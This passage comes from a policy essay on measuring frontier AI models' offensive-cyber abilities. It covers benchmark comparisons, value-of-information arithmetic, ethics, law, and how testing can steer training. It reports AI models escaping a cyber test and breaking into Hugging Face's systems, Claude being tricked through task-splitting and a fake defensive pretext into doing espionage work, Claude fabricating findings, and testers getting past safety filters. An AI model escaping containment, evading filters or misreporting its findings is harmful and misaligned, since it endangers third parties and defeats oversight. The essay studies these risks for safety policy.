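| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 65.2% | 52.7% |

Neither model completed a Firefox exploit. Anthropic did not explain the fall on CyberGym. A developer that assumed cyber skill follows general progress would have predicted a rise on that test.

### How close Opus 5 came to Mythos 5

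Opus 5, another model without deliberate cyber training, is the most informative case, because Anthropic published its scores beside those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. One can then ask how much of the distance between the two other models Opus 5 covered:

share of the gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz, this is (79.4 − 38.5) ÷ (80.0 − 38.5), or about 99%. For full exploits in Firefox, it is (52.4 − 8.8) ÷ (88.4 − 8.8), or about 55%. The table shows the same calculation for the other scores that Anthropic reports.

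| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench: runs in which the model ran its own code | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
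| Firefox 147: attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but got only roughly a third to three quarters of the way there on completed exploits. This would be expected if general programming skill carries over well to finding flaws and less well to exploiting them. On thezvi's reading, Opus 5 was also close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when both had two hours per flaw, but fell behind when they had six. It seems to have been less able to use the extra time to produce exploits.

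Anthropic's documents give two different rates for how often Opus 4.8 found a flaw on OSS-Fuzz. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 put it at 38.5%, while the cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 put it at 61.5%. The two rates add up to 100%, so someone probably swapped successes and failures. If the higher rate is correct, Opus 5 still closed about 97% of the gap, but its gain over Opus 4.8, which came without targeted training, shrinks from 41 percentage points to 18.

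The Firefox result depends heavily on a few bugs. The test has 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each, but in every attempt the model can choose the most promising of all the crashes. A model that can reliably exploit one good bug can therefore succeed repeatedly. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of full exploits fell from above 70% to 4.4% without the two easiest bugs. The cyber chapter for Opus 5 has no such breakdown, so the 55% may partly measure how reliably each model exploits the same two bugs.

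UK AISI's tests on whole networks show a smaller difference between the models. Opus 5 completed a range called The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in six. In a newer range, Doing Life, which adds antivirus software and some other basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside. Its ranges use common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model can do well on them without being especially good at writing new exploits.

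### What the comparison can say about abstention

In 410 attempts at the flaws in ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 ran its own code twice and Opus 5 did so 99 times. This is good evidence that leaving cyber tasks out of training did not keep Opus 5 near the level of its predecessor. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, a developer can leave these tasks out and still end up with a model that writes browser exploits.

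It is much harder to say whether abstention made any difference. The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the table could show how much capability Anthropic gave up by not training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but only if Anthropic did train Mythos 5 on them. The cyber chapter of Mythos 5's card doesn't describe any such training. If there was none, the gap comes from some other difference between the models, such as size.

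Mythos Preview's results also count against this reading. It built full Firefox exploits in 70.8% of attempts and took full control of 12 targets on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 52.4% and 4 for Opus 5. Yet Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills either. If Anthropic's statements about both models are accurate, abstaining from targeted training can't explain why Opus 5 was much worse at writing exploits.

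General ability doesn't obviously explain why Opus 5 lags behind Mythos 5 in exploit writing either. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic judged the two models comparable at AI research and development, and Opus 5 scored higher on three of the six automated tasks reported. Opus 5 may have missed some practice specific to exploit writing, or it may be a smaller model whose general training happened to suit the research tasks. Anthropic's cyber chapters do not give the models' sizes or describe their training in enough detail to distinguish these explanations.

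Opus 5 might also have surpassed Mythos 5 if Anthropic had trained it hard on cyber tasks. In that case, abstaining from such training lowered Opus 5's capability by more than the gap in the table. The 99% and 55% show where Opus 5 stood among Anthropic's models, but they do not measure how much of its skill came from general training.

A proper experiment would give two copies of a partly trained model the same further training, except that one would also practise on cyber tasks. The other could practise on unrelated tasks to keep the total amount of training equal. The developer would then test both copies with the same tools and budgets, and the difference in scores would directly estimate what targeted training adds. None of Anthropic's cyber chapters for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 contains such a comparison, though a developer could run one on a small model at modest cost.

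All of this also depends on Anthropic's unverified description of its own training. The company has a motive to describe powerful attack skills as accidental, because it would face harder questions if it had built them deliberately. But it also took a risk by saying so, since employees could contradict the statement if it were false. For now, the claim is plausible and fits the results reasonably well.

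Not training for offensive cyber capability may delay it but does not seem to prevent it, and any delay is probably longest for full exploits. Even there, the Mythos line's lead lasted only about two months, until Opus 5.5 caught up. This is evidence about abstention only if Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training.

### Whether a developer can remove the capability

If the skill arrives without targeted training, a developer that doesn't want it would have to remove it. This is difficult because the skill overlaps with ordinary programming, which is also why it appears. A developer could filter accounts of attacks out of the training data, but the model would still learn from ordinary code how memory works, how programs fail and how to track down a fault. Removing that knowledge too would ruin the model's ability to program and make it much less useful to defenders, who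 need it to find flaws before attackers do.

Exploit writing is a more realistic target for removal. It is where Opus 5 remained furthest behind Mythos 5, and its techniques for arranging memory and getting past a browser's defences are of little use in everyday programming. A developer might be able to weaken this skill without much damage elsewhere. The developer would need lower scores on exploit tests and steady scores on programming and repair to show this. Opus 4.7 doesn't meet this standard, because its programming improved but its exploit scores did not fall.

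The developer would also have to check that the skill was gone. A model may perform badly but still be able to recover the ability with a little further training. Testers could check for this by fine-tuning a copy on a few exploit tasks. If the scores quickly return to their old level, an attacker who obtained the model could restore the skill too.

Safeguards have lowered scores much more than Anthropic's attempt to remove the capability. With filters on, Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.1% of the flaws in CyberGym and Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0%, according to Anthropic, and both scored zero on the Firefox test. Sonnet 5 scored zero on CyberGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox with its default protections on.

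UK AISI tested the stronger filters on Fable 5 and within a few hours had a method that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic planned to keep improving the filters in response, which it can do while the model runs on Anthropic's systems. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the filters, and it would lack only the skills Anthropic had removed from the model itself.

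## The case for measuring

A developer cannot tell from its training plans how well a new model will attack computer systems, because this skill can improve without targeted training and does not always improve evenly. Testing can measure the skill, but it takes resources and is worth doing only if the result could change how the developer releases the model. If a high score would lead the developer to add safeguards or restrict access, testing could prevent serious harm.

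### Two decisions that followed from tests

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. In the tests that followed, the model found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic says it decided "based on these findings" to release the model only to a few partners for defensive work.

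Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven of these partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and adds that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to develop better safeguards first and test them on a less dangerous model.

According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. A test that only counted crashes would have given the company a much weaker reason to hold the model back.

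In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what people might do with it, and the model turned out to be harmless. Because Anthropic had a specific reason, it could choose a specific response, giving the model to the people who could repair the flaws.

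Not everyone thought the response was justified. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, noting that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released publicly, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two models were much further apart at writing complete exploits, so the comparison depends on the test. Even with similar scores, companies can reach different decisions because they may disagree about how well their safeguards work or how much harm to expect.

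A footnote in the model's system card states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. One reading of the footnote, in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, is that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter suggests more charitably that the model posed a specific threat, not the general kind of danger the policy addresses. On either reading, the policy did not tell Anthropic what to do with an alarming cyber result, so the company had to use its own judgement.

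OpenAI did have a rule for this. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, ties test results to required safeguards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra over about four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Tests from the past few days and expert assessments meant it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level |
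| August 18 | This preliminary evidence had made stronger monitoring and containment during training more urgent |
| September 1 | After further tests, it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | It released Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions |

OpenAI published the first of these announcements, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the morning after it reached its conclusion. It responded before it was certain, which is sensible when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for urgency, the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

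OpenAI says the framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. A developer that tests only the finished model would learn too late that it needed those safeguards during development. By then, its staff would have been training and using a dangerous model for weeks under ordinary security.

OpenAI still released Astra after the designation, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards at this level, not a permanent halt, and the company had been preparing since at least August 7. These facts count against the possible objection that a threshold crossed two days before launch is not much of a barrier. A test of the model's capability cannot show whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough.

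Test results can also lead to smaller changes. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters after finding that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than earlier models. It still allowed all users to search for flaws in source code.

It is difficult to show that the restrictions prevented attacks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Fable or Mythos class. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but it could also be because few people had access to the stronger models for most of that period, or because the report can only cover misuse that Anthropic noticed.

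### What a test is worth

To see when testing is worthwhile, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is past a dangerous threshold. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an expected 100 units of harm. Adding safeguards has a downside of 10 units whether or not the model is dangerous, because they take engineering work and their filters turn away some honest users. Assume that the safeguards always work.

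Without a test, the developer should guard the model, which costs 10, because releasing it unguarded costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average. With a perfect test, the developer would guard it only in the 20% of cases where guards are needed, so the expected cost falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The perfect test is therefore worth up to 10 − 2 = 8.

Real tests make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it correctly clears. If a developer guards whenever the test flags the model and releases it unguarded otherwise, then with sensitivity s and specificity q:

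expected cost = 0.2 × [10s + 100(1 − s)] + 0.8 × 10(1 − q)

The first part is the cost when the model is dangerous and the second is the cost when it is harmless.

| Policy | Average cost if dangerous | Average cost if harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never guard | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Always guard, without a test | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follow a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Follow a test with 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 28 | 1 | 6.4 |
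| Follow a test with 50% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 55 | 1 | 11.8 |

The test with 80% sensitivity is still well worth having, as it saves 3.6 compared with always guarding. The test with 50% sensitivity is worse than always guarding, because it misses half of the dangerous models and a developer that trusts it releases them without protection.

Trusting the test is the mistake. When the weaker test clears a model, the chance that the model is dangerous only falls from 20% to about 12%:

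(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 12%

At a 12% chance of danger, an unguarded release costs about 12 on average, more than the 10 for guards. A developer that knew how poor its test was would therefore guard the model anyway and lose only the price of the test. With the better test, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 5%, which is low enough to justify an unguarded release. With these numbers, a clean result justifies an unguarded release only if the test's sensitivity is above 60%.

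Weak elicitation makes a test less sensitive, so a dangerous model can look harmless. This can be worse than not testing at all, because a developer with a reassuring score may be less careful than one that knows it is ignorant of what its model can do.

A developer can't measure its test's sensitivity because it doesn't have a large set of models it already knows to be dangerous. One warning sign it can look for is a score that is still rising at the highest token limit, as Mythos Preview's was in UK AISI's tests. In that case, a low result is weak evidence of safety.

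The value of a test also depends on p, the probability the developer gave to the model being dangerous before running the test. Acting on the result of the test with 80% sensitivity has an expected loss of 28p + (1 − p), compared with 10 for always guarding the model and 100p for never guarding it. Acting on the test has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, most flags are false alarms, and above it, the developer should guard the model even after a clean result.

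This helps explain why OpenAI decided in December 2025 to treat each new model as though it could reach the company's High level. Once a company expects most of its new models to be dangerous, it makes sense to apply safeguards by default. Tests are then less useful for deciding whether a model needs safeguards than for deciding how strong they should be and who can have access.

Running a test costs little by comparison. Mythos Preview's three attempts at every flaw in ExploitBench cost about $25,000 in total, a tiny fraction of the usage credits Anthropic committed to the defensive work that followed its tests. Building a new test costs more, and a developer also has to account for the risk that a test will go wrong and do damage, as happened at Hugging Face.

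### Sonnet 4.5 and the espionage campaign

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that feedback from Anthropic's red teamers, who tried to misuse the model, suggested it "was unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Less than two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own.

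The attackers presumably used a model earlier than Sonnet 4.5, so the campaign doesn't show that the system card was wrong about that model. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, before it released Sonnet 4.5. Its account mentions Claude and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, but not a model version.

In a way, this makes the card look worse. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier Anthropic models on almost every cyber test, so a model that was probably weaker had already done something close to what the card judged Sonnet 4.5 unable to do. Anthropic had also known about the campaign for about two weeks when it released Sonnet 4.5. The card's cyber chapter does not discuss the campaign, so it is unclear whether Anthropic took it into account there.

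The tests gave the model less help than the attackers gave it. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University built cyber ranges, which are test networks of 25 to 50 computers, and the model had to break in and steal important data. The university's researchers had also developed Incalmo, a set of tools that helps a model carry out such attacks, but Anthropic left it out because its models had improved. Instead, it gave Sonnet 4.5 a command line and standard security tools. No model stole any important data in five of the networks, which Anthropic took as a sign of a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks.

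The attackers built the kind of support that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic reports that the attackers' software divided each attack into small tasks, passed these to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and were doing defensive testing. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and explore the network, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

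The system card did warn that larger token budgets, better tools and repeated attempts might already reveal much more ability than the tests had measured. Anthropic also knew of the trend, since it later wrote that its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. A reader who paid attention to both would have been less surprised by the campaign than one who remembered only the red teamers' verdict.

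The case has limits as evidence. The attackers succeeded against only a handful of their targets, and humans chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about how independent the AI was. If "mostly autonomous" means finishing an attack without human decisions, the card's judgement could still be correct. The case also does not refute the card's broader conclusion that Sonnet 4.5 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophic attack.

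A better test might not have changed Anthropic's decision either. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so a higher score would not have triggered stronger safeguards. After the campaign, the company improved its cyber filters and began working on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. It might have done both sooner, though, if its tests had shown what a skilled team with good software could do with Claude.

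### Measuring added harm

The espionage campaign also shows why it matters who is using the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for the most skilled and best-funded groups, though these may do the greatest harm. The Sonnet 4.5 card did list such groups as a concern, and said a model might help them significantly by doing only a small part of an attack. A model's failure to complete an attack alone is therefore weak evidence that it would not help them.

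Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that tests should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. He imagines a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes possible. The rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as money, expertise and access. A state already has most of the rungs and a beginner has few, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

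Put simply:

added harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

A benchmark score doesn't show how many attackers a model would help, how much it would raise their chances of success, or what they would target. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 beginners each have a 1% chance of carrying out a damaging attack, and that a model raises this to 3%. That adds 20 attacks on average. If the model also raises the chance for each of ten expert groups from 60% to 80%, that adds only two attacks on average, even though each expert group gains far more than each beginner. Those two attacks could still do more harm than the other 20 if the experts choose more important targets.

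CSIS recommends that testers compare what beginners, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. They should also report which obstacle the model removes, what humans still have to do, and whether the same ability helps defenders. This information is much more useful for a developer's release decision than a list of scores.

A trial with human participants is more expensive than a benchmark and takes weeks, while a benchmark can run overnight. Developers also cannot recruit a foreign intelligence service to take part. If a new model comes out during the trial, the results might be out of date by the time it ends. Benchmarks therefore remain useful as a quick check for deciding when a more careful study is worthwhile.

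The comparison with existing tools can also be misleading. If several companies release similarly capable models, each can claim that its own adds very little harm because attackers could use another company's, even though the models together may have added a lot. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with what attackers could do before any of these models existed.

Task scores are a better guide to added harm when models are autonomous. If a model can carry out a whole attack on request, the user's skills hardly matter, so a realistic test of the model alone comes close to measuring what the user could do with it.

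### Foreseeing a capability without intending it

The argument so far is about consequences. There is also an ethical argument, based on the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it.

Philosophers often illustrate this difference with two bomber pilots. One bombs a town to kill civilians and frighten the enemy into surrender. The other bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians next door. Many people think the first pilot does something worse. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, is meant to explain why. In its usual form, it permits an act with a bad effect if the act is acceptable in itself, the person intends the bad effect neither as a goal nor as a means, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

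A developer resembles the second pilot if it trains a model to program and foresees, but does not seek, an improvement in hacking. On this view, its conduct is easier to defend than training a model to attack.

Still, the doctrine favors abstention less than it may seem to. The harm we care about is an attack on a hospital or a bank, and a company that trains its model to write exploits for defenders doesn't intend that harm either. Unlike a company that abstains, it does intend the capability, but in both cases someone else would have to decide to misuse it.

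The last condition of the doctrine is more demanding, because a developer can't know whether its model's benefits justify the danger without some idea of how great the danger is. The second pilot would have a poor defence if he had refused to find out whether anyone lived next to the factory. Similarly, "we did not intend it" is at best an incomplete defence for a company that never tested its model.

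The political philosopher Michael Walzer made this requirement stricter in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that soldiers must try to reduce the civilian deaths they foresee, as well as avoid intending them, and must accept some risk to themselves in doing so. Applied to AI, his argument would mean that a developer that expects offensive skills to appear should look for them and accept some sacrifice, such as a delayed release or fewer customers, to limit the harm.

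Some philosophers reject the distinction between intended and foreseen consequences. The 19th-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that, in exact moral discussion, we should count all the consequences a person foresees as intended. If he is right, a developer earns no moral credit merely for not intending to improve offensive capabilities, and we should judge it by how much harm it expects and how it responds. The duty to measure would then be stronger, so people on both sides of this debate can accept it.

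A developer's duty to measure depends on what it could reasonably foresee. A company that had no reason to expect hacking skills from a programming model might have made an honest mistake by not testing for them. The makers of the most capable models now have reason to expect such skills, because Anthropic has published several examples of them appearing in models that it says it did not train for them. A small company that adapts a weak model has less reason to worry and could probably rely on the original developer's tests.

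Deliberately avoiding a test is worse than not thinking to run it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company could not escape liability through wilful blindness, which means believing that a fact is very probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The moral idea applies fairly well to a developer that suspects its model is dangerous and cancels the tests to avoid having the results on file, although the case does not create a legal duty to test AI models.

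### What the Menlo Report adds

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, sets out four ethical principles for research on computers and networks. Three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, an American guide to the ethics of research on human subjects. The Menlo Report was written for researchers, not companies that release AI products, so it applies to those companies only by analogy.

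*Respect for persons* means treating people as able to make their own decisions, normally by asking for their consent. The Menlo Report extends this concern to people the research may affect who are not its subjects. The people most at risk from a model's offensive skills are the owners of vulnerable computers, who usually haven't agreed to that risk. A developer can't ask all of them, so it has more reason to consider their interests itself.

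*Beneficence* requires researchers to systematically identify possible harms and benefits, reduce the harms, and plan what to do if something goes wrong. This supports measuring, since a developer can hardly assess harms if it doesn't know what its model can do. The requirement also limits how a developer may measure, because the tests are research that could hurt someone.

*Justice* concerns who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. The first partners to receive Mythos Preview included some of the richest companies in the world, for the good reason that a repair to a widely used operating system or browser protects everyone who installs it. But a small hospital with old, unusual software may get little from these repairs and face the same attackers later. Anthropic partly addressed this concern by announcing $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a way for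 open-source maintainers to apply for access.

Under *respect for law and public interest*, the principle that the Menlo Report added, researchers should obey the law, be open about their methods and results, and accept responsibility for what they do. A developer that tests a model and hides an alarming result would at best partly satisfy beneficence, because the people who could protect themselves would not know about the danger. A developer can describe what a model can do without publishing working exploits, report the flaws privately, and release the details after they are fixed.

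### Two replies to the ethical argument

One worry is that measuring could make "we did not intend it" a more convincing excuse. A company could avoid training on cyber tasks, publish a frightening test result, describe the skill as an accident, and release the model anyway, while looking both responsible and impressive.

Developers should give no weight to the excuse that a capability was unintended when they choose safeguards. An attacker can do the same damage with a skill the developer never wanted, and the thresholds in the industry's frameworks already apply regardless of where a skill came from. The excuse also weakens as results are published, because a company that has reported one model learning to write exploits without targeted training can't claim to be surprised when the next one does.

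Another objection is that measuring is useless unless the developer commits to acting on the result. The value-of-information argument implies this, since a test is worth nothing to a developer that would ignore the result. The example can also show why a developer might ignore it. The developer pays the full 10 for guards, while the harm of 100 falls mostly on other people. If it expected to bear only 5 of the 100, it would save money by releasing a model without guards even if it knew the model was dangerous, so no test would change its decision.

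A threshold set in advance is a partial solution, because a company that breaks its own public rule will lose some trust. OpenAI had such a rule for Astra. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one, so a commitment isn't strictly necessary. But when the decision depends on the good judgement of a few managers, they could easily choose not to restrict a model if a competitor is about to release a similar one.

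Results can also be useful to people other than the developer. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up over earlier ones, which gave governments and companies a reason to improve their defences whatever Anthropic did next. Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which would leave defenders limited time to prepare. A test without a commitment therefore has some value, as long as the developer shares the result. Cheng and colleagues call better measurement "necessary but not sufficient for responsible deployment", which seems right.

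### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty applies even if the provider never trained the model for cyberattacks.

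The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The Code's safety and security chapter names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. They must put at least as much effort into elicitation as realistic attackers could, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A test that gave a model much weaker tools than attackers could build would not meet the elicitation requirement.

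California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on companies' own rules. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe particular tests.

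California's law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses similar thresholds in the framework it wrote to comply with regulations. For cyberattacks, the California definition covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably not qualify, because humans approved the main steps and Anthropic reported no damage on that scale. A developer could therefore comply with this part of the law and still learn little about how much its model helps a skilled human attacker.

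New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The US federal government has put its effort into testing models itself. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. The deadline did not itself require developers to test anything. It also does not seem to have settled how to test. In the CSIS article, finished after the deadline, Musheno still urged the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop tests for different kinds of attacker, and Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and independent evaluators.

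## How measuring can steer development

A developer tests a model so that people will act on the results. Some of those actions reduce risk, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Others could make the next model better at cyberattacks, even if nobody at the company intended it. Measuring a capability can lead to improving it in five main ways, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

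### The score becomes a goal

When a company reports a score for every new model, its staff can see which scores lag behind and its customers can see which company leads. Researchers may then try to raise the score, or managers may ask them to.

*Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small team that worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. To check whether the model had improved, Anthropic used two offensive tests, Cybench and CyberGym. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1, a larger model from two months earlier, did with ten.

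Anthropic decided to help defenders before it looked for a way to check its progress, so the tests did not cause this work. But the company tested the same skills that its team had worked on. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that for this model it "specifically focused on tracking" flaw-finding, patching and basic penetration testing. Once a team has the job of improving a skill, the model's score on that skill also measures the team's performance.

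A score can also help to sell a product. *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, an Anthropic page for security customers, advertises that the model behind the company's technology is "number one on CyberGym". CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, which is useful to attackers as well as defenders. A company that advertises first place presumably wants to keep it, but the page isn't evidence that Anthropic changed a model's training to do so.

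Turning an offensive test into a goal is more dangerous when the test is well made. On ExploitBench, where software checks each step with fresh random values, the main way to raise the score is to get better at writing exploits. On a weak test, the model may instead learn tricks that raise the score, which is the usual worry about chasing scores. Those tricks spoil the test but make the model no better at attacking.

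### The score helps choose the model

Developers usually train more than one version of a model, trying different data and settings and saving copies along the way. If they see the cyber scores before they choose which version to release, the scores can affect their choice.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a developer has ten versions whose cyber scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, so that a typical version is about 2 points away from the average. The developer ranks the versions by some measure and keeps the top one. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer's measure has a correlation of r with the cyber score, then:

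expected rise in the cyber score = r × 1.54 × 2 points

Suppose the developer chooses a version on general quality alone, and general quality has a correlation of 0.5 with the cyber score because better models also tend to be better at attacking. The chosen version will then score about 1.5 points above the average on the cyber test. The test doesn't cause this rise, since the developer would have picked the same version without it. If the developer also counts the cyber score, and the correlation between its basis for choosing and the cyber score becomes 0.8, the rise is about 2.5 points. The test causes the extra point or so, but would add nothing if the developer read the score only after choosing.

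The equation r = (0.5 + w) ÷ √(1 + w + w²) shows how heavily the cyber score would have to count, where w is the score's weight relative to general quality, with both measured in standard deviations.

| Weight of the cyber score relative to general quality | r | Expected rise in the cyber score | Share of the possible gain in general quality that the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 points | 100% |
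| 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 points | 99.7% |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.5 points | 92% |
| Only the cyber score counts | 1.00 | 3.1 points | 50% |

A developer could give the cyber score about two-thirds as much weight as general quality and still keep 92% of the available gain in quality. The loss would be so small that colleagues who weren't looking for this weighting might never notice it.

The effect could also build up. If the developer makes five such choices in a row, each time starting from the last winner and with the same spread of scores, the test's contribution grows to between 4 and 5 points. That is still small compared with the differences between recent models. Opus 5's rate of full Firefox exploits was more than 43 points above Opus 4.8's, and selection on this scale couldn't explain much of the increase.

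Part of the spread between versions will be luck, because the same model can score slightly differently on each run of a test. A developer that picks the highest-scoring version is therefore partly selecting for luck. The model then improves by less than the calculation suggests, and its published score overstates its ability.

No developer seems to have said publicly that it chose a commercial model partly for its offensive score. The clearest documented use of such a score to choose between versions is from an OpenAI research project in which the team tried to make a model as dangerous as possible.

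### The test becomes training material

A test of offensive cyber capability consists of a task, a safe place to attempt it, and usually a program that checks whether the attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs the same three things, so anyone who has built the test already has much of what they would need to train a model to carry out cyberattacks.

In August 2025, most cyber tests had not yet been used in this way. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared existing test environments and called the lack of ones designed for training "a critical gap". To fill it, the researchers, from Amazon and Monash University, turned 658 capture-the-flag challenges from a public teaching archive into practice environments. Their software set up each one in about half a second, a job that can take an expert an hour.

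Two existing models then attempted the challenges, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on 486 records of successful attempts. The fine-tuned models scored up to 9.9 percentage points higher on three tests of offensive cyber capabilities. The researchers had removed the three challenges that also appeared in those tests, so the models probably had not just memorized the answers.

Others soon began training models on tasks originally built as tests. *Mastermind* (2026) describes a system in which one model learns to propose strategies and a second, fixed model carries them out. The first model learns from graded feedback on how far the second gets through CyberGym's tasks.

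Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, went further and included this kind of task in the main training of a general-purpose model. Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on programming, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. In the cyber tasks, the model gets a software project and a known bug and must construct an input that triggers the bug. Xiaomi calls this a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies exploit development. It chose the task partly because OSS-Fuzz has tens of thousands of confirmed bugs to train on.

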